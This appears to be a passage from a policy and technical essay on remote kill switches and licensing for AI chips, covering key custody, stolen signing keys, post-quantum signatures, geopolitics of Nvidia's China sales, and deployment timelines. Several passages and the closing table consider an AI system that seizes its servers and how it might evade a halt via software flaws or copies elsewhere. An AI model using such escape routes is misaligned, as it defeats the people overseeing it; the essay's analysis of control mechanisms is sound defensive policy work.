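|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
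| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

With expiring licences, the same rule also determines how many holders can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Any three of the five can do so if a licence needs three signatures, and any two can if it needs four. Which governments should hold keys is a political question.

The yearly figures can understate the risk, because a thief who steals one holder's part of the key this year still has it next year. Over five years, each holder has about a 23% chance of being compromised, and the chance that a thief has collected at least three parts is about 8%. If the holders replaced their parts every year, that 8% would fall to about 0.6%.

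They can do this without changing the chips. One method, secret sharing, hides the private key in a curve. Take a toy key of 7 and the curve *f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*². The five holders receive its values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so the holders of the first three can recover the key:

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7.

Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so two shares reveal nothing about the key. To replace the shares, the holders add another curve that is zero at *x* = 0, such as *x* + *x*². The first three shares become 14, 29 and 52, which still give 7. A thief who combined the old 12 with the new 29 and 52 would get 1 instead of 7.

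Recovering the whole key on one computer, even briefly, would expose it to theft. Threshold signing avoids this by letting the holders produce a signature jointly without assembling the key. The chip receives an ordinary signature, so the authoriser can change the holders, or the number required, without new hardware. But a buyer can't tell from the chip whether five parties control it or only one. If the chip instead checked separate signatures from several holders, the buyer could verify which signatures it required, but nobody could change that requirement later.

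### Why the holders may not fail independently

The 0.12% figure holds only if each holder's risk is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Five holders might well buy the same model of HSM, run the same software and hire the same contractor to maintain it. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of a shared flaw that compromises all of them, the risk of theft rises to about 1.1%, almost ten times as high.

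Thiergart and colleagues address a similar problem in network equipment. They propose encrypting links between sites twice, using devices from different suppliers, following an American government practice called the "Rule of Two". Key holders could likewise use modules from different manufacturers. This wouldn't help if all five relied on the same false list of approved chips, because they would all sign the same bad licence even if nobody had compromised a key.

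Key holders can also become unavailable at the same time. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, looks after a master signing key that it can use only when several appointed people take part. In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed a signing ceremony by a few days. The pandemic then stopped most participants from travelling to the next ceremony, in April. ICANN held it with fewer people in the room and signed nine months' worth of material instead of the usual three. It coped partly because it could sign in advance. A licensing authority could also sign in advance in the firmware version, but not in the version where the chip must generate a nonce first.

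### The Clipper chip

Nvidia argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure, and cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a warning. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Clipper to encrypt telephone calls while letting authorised investigators listen. Each chip had a secret key, and the government split a copy of it between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury Department so that neither could use the key alone.

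At the start of a call, a Clipper chip sent an access field, a short block of data from which investigators could recover the key for that call. The receiving chip would not work without a valid field. Matt Blaze of AT&T reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that users could get such devices to accept a false field. The chip checked the field using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a false field would sometimes pass by chance. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators couldn't recover its key.

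Nvidia says the flaws could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". Blaze's result was narrower, because it let users escape the government's access but didn't let strangers listen to their calls. It also didn't show that anyone had stolen the keys from the two agencies. For a kill switch, the result is mainly a warning that the chip's owner could get around it. A government can guard its keys perfectly and still lose control because of a weak check in a device it doesn't possess. Petrie's 128-bit nonces easily avoid that weakness, but a designer could make a different mistake.

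Clipper is a poor guide to how often centrally held keys leak, because few people bought the devices and the programme soon faded. The harm from a leak would also have been different, since anyone with both halves of a Clipper key could have listened to private calls, whereas a licence key doesn't let its holder read anything on the chip.

### Stolen keys at Nvidia and MSI

Thieves have stolen signing keys from hardware companies, including Nvidia. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and later published two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Other criminals used them to make malicious programs look like genuine Nvidia software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia lift a restriction on what owners could do with their graphics cards, a limit on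 cryptocurrency mining.

The published keys were for Windows software, not the ones Nvidia's chips use to check their own firmware, so the theft isn't evidence that anyone could have unlocked a chip. But it does show that an expiry date protects a system only if the device checking the signature enforces the date.

The theft from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, is a closer parallel. In spring 2023 the ransomware group Money Message stole MSI's data and published it. Binarly, a firmware-security company, found keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products. It also found private keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, and these affected 116 products. To use Boot Guard, a computer's manufacturer permanently fuses a fingerprint of its public key into each machine. MSI could choose new keys for future products but couldn't change the fingerprint in machines it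 had already sold.

A licensing authority that hardwired its public key would have the same problem if its private key were stolen. The Nvidia and MSI cases don't show how often keys are stolen from well-guarded modules that require a quorum. Those keys should be harder to steal than ones that intruders can copy from a company's network. But companies like Nvidia and MSI would hold the firmware keys for a licensing system, and both failed to keep their signing keys safe.

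### Replacing a key

Suppose a chip has two hardwired public keys, A and B, and a thief steals private key A. The authoriser could use private key B to sign an order telling every chip to stop accepting A. Honest owners would deliver the order to their chips, but a smuggler using key A would discard it, just as they would discard a stop signal.

A chip ordered to stop accepting a key would have to keep a record of that order when it loses power. The main security block in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has no memory that survives a loss of power, so it would accept the revoked key again after a restart. Some of the alternative blocks have antifuses, which could record the revocation permanently.

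A better approach is to make the signing key itself expire. The authoriser could keep a master key offline and use it only to approve an everyday key for, say, three months at a time. The everyday key would sign the licences, and a thief who stole it could use it for three months at most. FlexHEG's compulsory firmware updates could also limit how long a stolen key works, by delivering new public keys. Both methods need the chip to measure time reliably, and neither helps if a thief steals the master key or the key that signs updates.

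*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key affects fewer chips. This conflicts somewhat with hardwiring, because the factory would have to change at least part of the printed pattern for each batch. Antifuses make separate keys easier to provide, but they bring back the risk that someone programs the wrong key.

Giving each batch of chips its own key doesn't reduce the expected number of chips affected by theft. Suppose there are 20 batches of 50,000 chips, and each key has an independent 0.12% yearly chance of being stolen. The chance of losing at least one key is about 2.4%, compared with 0.12% if all the chips share a single key, but each stolen key exposes only 5% of the chips. That is probably a good trade-off for export controls, where 50,000 unlocked chips would be a serious leak but wouldn't ruin the system.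 The benefit disappears if the authoriser keeps all 20 keys in the same module, because a thief who breaks into it gets them all.

If the authoriser loses every copy of its private licence key, it cannot switch to a new one, because the matching public key is hardwired into the chips. Keeping backups is the only protection unless the chips already contain a second public key. The authoriser could then use the second private key to keep the chips running, but that key could also be stolen.

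### When the signature method stops being safe

All these precautions assume that nobody can calculate a private key from the matching public key. A powerful enough quantum computer could do this for elliptic-curve signatures and for RSA, an older method. Because every chip holds the public key, a thief with such a computer wouldn't need to break into an HSM or corrupt any key holders.

AI may weaken some cryptography sooner. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies are withholding their methods. They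 plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

Neither statement names an algorithm, and nor does a brief statement from NIST, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. NSA guidance published at the same time does name several methods for operators to remove, including some that companies widely use to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't say anyone has broken these methods, and that none had government approval for national-security systems anyway. The list therefore doesn't show what the companies found. A chip designer outside the small group that knows the details can't tell whether a particular older method is affected, though Anthropic and OpenAI say that NIST's post-quantum standards are not.

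Most computer systems can change their signature methods, but slowly. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that operators must set up new roots of trust, the keys on which all later checks depend, before they can issue new certificates. It estimates that the whole job will take months or years. Equipment is another bottleneck. Only 16 post-quantum products had the current federal security certification in September 2026, so an authoriser would have few certified hardware security modules to choose from.

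A cryptographic method built into a chip's circuits can't be changed. In a press release reprinted by Design & Reuse, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Buyers who choose hardware that can't be updated may have to replace it. The NSA recommends leaving enough processing power and memory for future methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says the advice gives the ability to replace a method as much importance as its strength.

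Replacing the signature method is a problem for Petrie's security blocks, which are cheap because each contains little more than a circuit for one method. FlexHEG's guarantee processor could load a new method as software, but then whoever controls the update key can also replace the rules. A designer has to choose between making the signature method permanent and accepting that risk.

The choice of signature scheme is more urgent because new chips that used only elliptic-curve signatures would be spreading just as American agencies were supposed to be abandoning them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware takes 3.7 to 7.9 years to develop and spread, so a project starting now would reach wide use between about 2030 and 2034. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells federal agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end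 of 2030. Matishak and Martin give 2031 as the deadline for digital signatures on the most important government systems.

A broken signing method would do less harm with licences than with stop signals. Forged licences would let any chip run, but they couldn't shut down other people's chips as forged stop signals could. The danger would also end when the chips wore out, whereas an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them if the encryption is later broken.

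### Mixing methods

Switching to a single post-quantum method would leave the same weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. Anyone can verify the attack by checking that the code recovers keys and signs messages of their choice, which in a licensing system could include a licence. HAWK was only a candidate and no production system used it, but a designer who had built it into a chip could not now remove it.

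In November 2026 Anthropic also published research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's new signature standards. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break the standard but became somewhat less confident in its long-term security. Soghoian stresses that this work is separate from the undisclosed findings, and Anthropic says the two are unrelated.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes addressing this problem by combining its shared-secret blocks with blocks that use different public-key methods, ideally including several that resist quantum computers. The public-key methods should depend on different mathematics. For example, a chip could use both ML-DSA, which is based on lattices, and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hashes, so that progress in breaking lattice-based methods wouldn't defeat both.

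Post-quantum signatures are much larger than elliptic-curve ones. If the authoriser signed every nonce separately, the licences for one chip with 10,000 blocks would take up:

| Signature method | Size of one signature | Licences for one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve | 64 bytes | 0.64 megabytes |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 bytes | 24 megabytes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 bytes | 79 megabytes |

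A site with 100,000 chips would have to bring in 2.4 terabytes at each renewal with ML-DSA alone. A hash tree would eliminate most of this data, since each chip would need only one signature per method. The checking circuits might also need more than the 40,000 transistors that the paper allows for each elliptic-curve block.

Like requiring all five key holders, mixing methods protects against theft but makes it more likely that a lost key will disable the chips. Suppose each chip has four groups of blocks, each with its own method and key, and can't work without all four. An attacker who breaks one method still has to defeat the other three. But losing any one of the four keys would stop every chip. If each key has an independent 0.12% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing at least one is almost 0.5%.

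## Which governments could order a halt, and why buyers object

Even if nobody stole or lost a key, buyers would still have to accept the authoriser's right to use it. A cloud company in France or a university in Brazil would be buying machines that officials in another country could lawfully turn off.

### Who could halt whose chips

If the US government alone could sign and renew the licences, it could stop any licensed chip in the world by refusing to renew its licence. American courts or Congress might restrain the government, but a foreign buyer would have little influence over either.

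Giving the key to the manufacturer offers the buyer only limited protection, because the manufacturer must eventually obey its home country's law. It might delay an order or fight it in court, but it could also withhold licences for its own reasons, such as an unpaid bill. The Center for Data Innovation imagines Nvidia selling 10,000 GPUs to an Indian technology company, which then resells them to a Chinese firm. Either Nvidia or the US government could refuse further licences. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, thinks the US government could plausibly direct companies to disable chips remotely in wartime.

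Several governments could share the power to order a halt. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that must be signed by any one government in a group, by a majority, or by all of them. They also describe chips that enforce fixed rules, so nobody decides individual cases. The table uses five member states as an example.

| Who controls the licences | Who can halt chips | Who can block a halt |
|---|---|---|
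| One government | That government, anywhere in the world | Only its own courts and legislature |
| The manufacturer, under its government's orders | Either of them, for every licensed chip the company made | The manufacturer, for as long as it can resist an order |
| Five states, one signature needed | All five, by refusing together | Any one member |
| Five states, three signatures needed | Any three members | Any three members |
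| Five states, all signatures needed | Any one member | Nobody, unless all five sign |
| Fixed rules | Nobody; a chip blocks only work that breaks a rule | Nobody, unless someone can change the rules |

### One refusal is enough

If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* states, any *k* of them can keep a chip running, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it by refusing to sign. Lowering *k* so that one hostile government can't stop buyers' chips alone therefore also lets a smaller group keep forbidden chips running.

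If one member's signature is enough to renew a chip's licence, no government can shut down another's chips on its own. But a member secretly training a banned model could renew the licences of the chips it was using.

Under a unanimity rule, any member can shut down chips by refusing to sign their licences. Suppose the United States, China and three other countries must all sign, and China stops signing for chips in America during a trade dispute. If the licences last seven days, those chips all stop within a week, even if the other four governments object. The United States could retaliate by refusing to sign for chips in China, and fear of this might restrain both countries. That fear would do less to restrain a member with few AI chips of its own.

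If all five states must sign a stop signal, any one of them can prevent the halt. Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or a majority of a set of governments could reduce any single party's control over an off-switch. This is true of a majority rule, but requiring unanimous approval to renew expiring licences increases each government's control, because any one of them can cause a halt by refusing to sign.

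Ansari also lists an unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem. A government might fail to sign because of a coup, a cyberattack or an argument between ministries, and under a unanimity rule its silence would stop the chips just as a refusal would. A designer could treat silence as consent after three days, but a chip can't distinguish a government that stayed silent from one whose objection was blocked by the chip's owner. The owner could then keep the chip running by disconnecting it, just as with a stop signal. A shared server could count the objections instead, but every member would have to trust whoever ran it.

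A treaty could also require a vote before any member refuses to sign. A member that refused on its own would then be breaking the treaty, but its signature would still be missing.

States that can make their own chips have another way out. Petrie and colleagues point out that they could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the mechanism. Their model suggests that an agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, if racing carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning was worth less than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. A simple calculation shows how these numbers fit together. If the agreement is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, breaking it is worth:

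0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01.

At those limits, a government would gain almost nothing by leaving the agreement. If its leaders thought winning was worth twice as much as the agreement, leaving would be worth 1.35. The agreement's stability therefore depends heavily on how much each government wants to win, which chips cannot measure.

### Rules without discretion

Fixed rules would avoid votes and refusals. In David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG, chips would check their own compliance with rules that several governments had agreed on. The chips would never report to an authority, and the rules would limit what later rules could require. A government couldn't use such a system to punish one company or country, because every chip would follow the same rules.

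The system also couldn't do much of what governments want from a kill switch. A chip can't identify its owner, so the system couldn't distinguish a smuggler from a lawful buyer. No one could use it to halt a dangerous AI system that was following the rules, either.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of the original idea were probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip can't observe malicious intent. If someone uses it to search for weaknesses in software, the calculations may look the same whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. Restricting which rules can be added later is also very hard. Designers would have to define a "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one in an update, then enforce that definition with permanent firmware, which would have to be right the first time. Without that restriction, whoever can update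 the rules can add a kill switch.

Even a simple rule about location can give someone discretion over which chips work. If a chip works only when it can confirm that it is near a trusted server, whoever runs the server can disable the chip by ignoring its messages. Petrie and colleagues suggest the chips could send anonymous messages, although the server's operator might refuse to answer any chip that didn't identify itself. Chips could also accept confirmation from servers in several countries, so no single country could cut them off.

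### The H20 dispute

The case of Nvidia's H20 chip shows how strongly a government can react to a kill switch that may not exist. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China, but the Trump administration blocked its sale there in April 2025. In May, two members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have security mechanisms to prevent smuggling. The administration lifted the block in mid-July, and Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China.

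About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. It also mentioned calls in Congress for tracking, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

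The claim about tracking was plausible. Kellerman says Nvidia has confirmed that its AI chips can collect and transmit location data, and describes a start-up's demonstration on an H100. The chip sent messages to Google data centres around the world, and the response times showed its position to within 500 kilometres. The claim about remote disabling had much weaker support, since Tang reports no evidence for it beyond the unnamed experts. Outsiders can't verify Nvidia's denial because they can't inspect the full design of its chips.

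In August, Nvidia followed its denial by arguing that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. It pointed out that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, as well as AI data centres. It also rejected the comparison with features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use them. It instead compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

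The danger of a single point of failure is real, but the medical scanners are a weaker example, because most proposals concern only high-performance data-centre chips. Nvidia also compares kill switches with Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws in processors that companies rushed to fix. That comparison suits a secret backdoor better than a licence requirement stated in the sales contract. A buyer who had read the contract would know about the remote control, but might still refuse to buy the chips.

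Nvidia's emphasis on the owner's choice has also become harder to reconcile with its products. In 2025 it presented its monitoring software as optional, but it has since told foreign "neocloud" providers that they will have to use Fleet Intelligence, its location tool.

### What China bought afterwards

By 2026 the argument over sales to China had moved to a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. President Trump agreed in 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and his administration eased the licensing rules in January 2026. It then approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

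Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached Chinese buyers. In July, the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). That month Chinese officials told leading AI companies they could buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

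In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October.

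These numbers are hard to reconcile. At $20,000 each, which is probably a low price, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 H200s. Either the stockpile includes chips that Nvidia sold at other times or that came from other sellers, or the estimate of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

Kress didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that it came a day after new American export rules and within days of Jensen Huang's departure as chief executive. Huang was back in the job by December, when senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling. Their committee's Republican chairman said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", Mollman reports. So American politicians were pressing Nvidia to cut its sales to China while Beijing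 was already telling Chinese companies to buy less from it.

It is unclear how much the fear of a kill switch affected Beijing's decision. AsiaOne attributes the decision to reluctance to rely more on American technology, and doesn't mention a switch. A short AI-generated summary on The Straits Times' page mentions cybersecurity concerns as well as protecting China's chip industry, but that is weak evidence. Even without a switch, China had reason to worry about dependence, because Washington had shown in April 2025 that it could suddenly cut off new supplies.

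### Why a foreign switch worries allies too

The United States already treats China as a rival, but the Center for Data Innovation argues that close American allies would also dislike a switch under Washington's control. It accuses American policymakers of a double standard, because they have worried that China might remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. By the same reasoning, any country that bought American chips with a kill switch should worry about the United States.

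A buyer that trusts the current American government could still object, because a later president might use the switch in a dispute over trade or defence spending, and the buyer would have no time to replace its chips. The threat could influence a negotiation even if nobody carried it out.

Kellerman compares this with European worries about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. Rumours that the jet had a kill switch were false, but it depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the United States largely controls. A former US defence official called this dependence a "kill chain". AI chips depend less on their maker from day to day, so a kill switch would give the United States a power over them that it mostly lacks now.

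The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for this kind of pressure, in which a state that controls the hub of an economic network uses that control to coerce others. Kellerman applies the idea to chip design, where Nvidia has an estimated 70% to 95% of the market for AI chips. In 2020, the United States used a similar position against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei by threatening to deny American software and equipment to foreign chipmakers that supplied Huawei.

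European governments want to depend less on American technology. The EU Chips Act commits €43 billion to raising Europe's share of global chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, although Kellerman cites a forecast of only 11.7%. But the European Union would have reasons to pay for this even without a proposed kill switch. Neither Kellerman nor the Center for Data Innovation names an allied government that has refused to buy chips because of a kill switch. Allied buyers might well complain about a switch but accept it, because they have few alternatives.

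### What might reassure buyers

One reply to these objections is to let buyers inspect the whole design. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be open source, with experts from rival countries reviewing each design decision and taking apart samples to check that they match the design. This could have helped in the H20 dispute, which involved an alleged hidden switch. It would help less with a switch that everyone knows about, because a buyer could confirm that only the US government could use it and still object to the US government having it.

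The order in which governments adopted the system would also matter. Petrie and colleagues sketch one path in which the United States might first require the technology in certain foreign data centres as part of its export controls, and an international body would oversee it only later. They accept that nobody could fully trust the early chips, because they would have been made without international scrutiny. A country that first encountered flexHEG as an American export rule might be slow to see it as a neutral treaty tool.

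If a halt required signatures from a majority of the governments holding keys, each of them could be fairly confident that one rival couldn't shut down its chips. But most countries would probably have no key and would depend on a group of foreign governments instead of one. They might still prefer the group, because rival governments would seldom agree to punish the same outsider.

Another approach is to limit what the authoriser can stop. Petrie and colleagues propose baseline rules, which they compare to a "bill of rights", for chips whose licences have expired. These chips could still work in a small cluster, or run models that governments had already approved as safe. Most chips that only ran popular models might then never need a licence. The authoriser could still prevent large new training runs, but refusing a licence would no longer shut down a hospital or bank that used an approved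 model.

These guarantees would be worth little unless they were permanent, which would make mistakes hard to correct. Governments couldn't withdraw permission to run a model they had approved and later found dangerous. If an approved model took over its servers, the baseline rules would protect it from the halt. A software flaw in those rules would also be hard to fix, because a power to force changes on owners could also be used to remove the guarantees.

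Governments could instead make voluntary commitments. A flexHEG owner could accept rules for a fixed period and let others verify that nobody could remove them early. Two rival states could take turns, each committing a few more of its chips after the other had done so. If one state failed to renew its commitments, the other would get some warning that it planned to leave. Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that verifies what chips are doing without enforcing rules. It would give no government new coercive power, but it couldn't be used to halt chips.

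### Buyers who choose other chips

If a kill switch drives buyers to other chips, it covers fewer of the chips that matter. Buyers who expect someone to use it against them have the most reason to avoid it.

Suppose a manufacturer would normally sell a million chips, 100,000 of them to buyers that the authoriser might one day want to stop. After it adds a kill switch, those buyers take 60% of their orders elsewhere, and the other buyers take 5% of theirs. The switch then covers 895,000 chips, almost 90% of the original million, but only 40,000 of the 100,000 that the authoriser cared about.

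How much a buyer's refusal matters depends on what the switch is for. An export-control agency might be content if a hostile state refused the chips, because that state would then have to make do with worse ones or none. Beijing has partly achieved this aim itself by leaving H200s in Hong Kong. Refusal would do more harm to a treaty or an emergency halt, because the replacement chips would be outside its reach.

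Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. So the Chinese government is holding back purchases more than the companies are. Companies willing to buy from smugglers would probably also accept some risk of a kill switch if the chip was fast enough, though they would pay less for that chip and more for older chips without a kill switch.

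Chinese-made chips are replacing some of Nvidia's in China. James says they now dominate the home market, and officials want companies to prioritise them for running finished models. Training is harder to move because, according to AsiaOne, no Chinese chip yet matches the H200's capabilities. A kill switch aimed at large training runs would therefore lose coverage in China more slowly than one aimed at all AI computing. That advantage may not last long, though assessments differ. Ansari cites one that China is generations behind in parts of chipmaking and another that its newest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

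Ansari also describes a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation. A kill switch could add to that effect, since it would give buyers a reason to stop buying American chips even when they were legally for sale. Once China could export competitive chips, other countries that feared an American switch could buy those instead.

### Is the main obstacle political?

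According to Ansari, the main objection to remote disabling is "political, not technical". The H20 dispute supports this view, since China objected without any public evidence that the chip had a kill switch. Better engineering wouldn't have removed the objection, because a switch that the chip's owner can't disable is even more threatening to a state that doesn't control it.

But remote disablement is still at the research stage by Ansari's ratings, and so is licensing hardware that could withstand tampering by a state's laboratories.

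The political and technical problems also make each other worse. A government that suspected a rival's laboratories could disable the kill switch would expect to be the only one still bound by a treaty. Petrie and colleagues treat sovereignty as a problem that would remain even if engineers solved the technical ones.

Political objections may matter less when a government applies a kill switch only within its own borders. It can require the switch by law, and domestic owners can't easily claim that a foreign power is threatening them. They may still fear abuse, but building a switch that works would probably be harder than overcoming their objections. When chips are exported, the buyer's government can reject them before anyone tests whether the switch works.

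Sharing control of kill switches among several governments is meant to make them acceptable abroad, but the engineering is even less mature. Ansari gives such joint control over training runs the lowest rating, "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype, and designers haven't worked out how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories or how much delay the approvals would add.

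## What hardware can enforce, and what must be done by other means

A kill switch could stop only the chips that contain one, even if governments agreed on who should hold the keys. Manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips without a kill switch and will keep selling them until somebody finishes a design that includes one.

### How quickly a new mechanism could spread

Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into the chip, and another four years to deploy them widely enough, according to a CNAS estimate that Ansari cites. Work begun at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years, a range with a shorter minimum but almost the same maximum.

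A simple model shows why four years of deployment might be enough. Call the world's AI computing power on launch day 1 unit, none of it covered by the switch. Suppose that the total doubles every year, that every chip made after launch has the switch, and that no old chip wears out. After one year there are 2 units, of which 1 is covered. After *t* years the covered share is 1 − 1/2ᵗ, so after four years it is:

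1 − 1/16 ≈ 94%.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate and on how many manufacturers take part.

| Years after launch | Total doubles each year | Total grows 30% a year | Total doubles, but only half of new computing power has the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 23% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 41% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 54% | 44% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% | 47% |

Doubling is a fairly cautious assumption. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites forecasts from 2025 that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. The last column is closer to what would happen if a large rival chip industry refused to take part, and its figures cannot exceed 50%.

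These percentages make the switch look better than it is, because the old chips are still there. In the first column, the uncovered computing power is 1 unit on launch day and still 1 unit four years later. Its share shrinks only because the covered computing power grows. A secret project doesn't need a large share of the world's chips, and the remaining 6% would be as much computing power as the whole world had on launch day.

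Delays in development add to this stock. If computing power doubles every year, a design that takes 18 months will launch when the world has 2.8 times as much as today, and one that takes four years will launch when it has 16 times as much. None of that computing power would have the switch, so finishing in 18 months instead of four years would reduce the amount without it by more than 80%.

Old chips eventually wear out, which the model does not include. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years, but an owner who wants to avoid the switch has a good reason to keep old chips running longer and might pay extra for second-hand ones.

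Ansari adds that the opportunity may not last. Controls in the chip are practical partly because so few companies can make advanced chips, and that concentration could weaken in about the time the controls take to develop and spread.

### What an update could add to existing chips

A firmware update is the cheapest way to add a switch to chips already in use. It could add a licence check of the kind Petrie proposed in 2024, and perhaps a limit on how much work the chip does. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its calculations, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips. Ansari reports RAND's suggestion that a licence could cap these counts, so the chip would stop after a permitted amount of computing.

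Ansari considers metering with a chip's counters the cheapest form of metering and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. Engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's firmware interfaces give access to them. Ansari would use them in the near term for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and save enclosed designs like flexHEG for cases that need more assurance.

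A firmware update can't add circuits, so a chip made without security blocks, tamper sensors or enough secure memory will never have them, unless someone later seals the whole chip in an enclosure. Someone also has to install the update, and a smuggler with 500 offline chips can choose not to. Rollback protection doesn't help, because it prevents a chip from returning to older firmware only after the chip has accepted the newer version.

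The manufacturer has some influence over owners who still want updates. Nvidia could put the licence check in a firmware version that all later drivers required. Smugglers couldn't get around this by copying the update from a lawful customer, since every copy would contain the check. But owners who only ran models they already had could keep their old software for years.

An update may be most useful on chips that haven't shipped yet. The manufacturer could install the licence check at the factory without waiting for a new circuit design, and a chip that smugglers diverted a year later would still have it. This wouldn't affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably already reached China.

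### The four cases compared

The table assumes that the chips have the switch and that licences last seven days. The times run from when the authoriser decides to act.

| | Stop signal | Firmware licence | Circuit-level licence | Physical disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperating data centre** | Seconds. Reliable, because the operator keeps the route open | Up to 7 days. Reliable, because the operator has no wish to tamper | Up to 7 days, or at once if the power also goes off. Reliable | Minutes. Very reliable, because staff can see the result |
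| **Smuggler's cluster** | Seconds, if it arrives. Unreliable, because the chips are often offline | Up to 7 days. Fairly reliable until somebody finds a flaw that works on every chip | Up to 7 days. More reliable, because the smuggler probably has to alter each chip | Minutes once officials are inside. Unreliable, because they may never find the building |
| **Hostile state** | Seconds, if it arrives. Very unreliable, because the state can block it | Up to 7 days, if it works. Unreliable, because state laboratories could probably break the lock | Up to 7 days, if it works. Uncertain, because nobody has tested it against a state | Not available without the state's consent, short of sabotage or war |
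| **AI system controlling its servers** | Seconds. Doubtful through the host software, better by a separate route | Up to 7 days. Fairly reliable, unless the system finds a software flaw | Up to 7 days, or at once if the power goes off. More reliable, because the system probably can't alter circuits | Minutes at a known site. Reliable, unless copies are running elsewhere |

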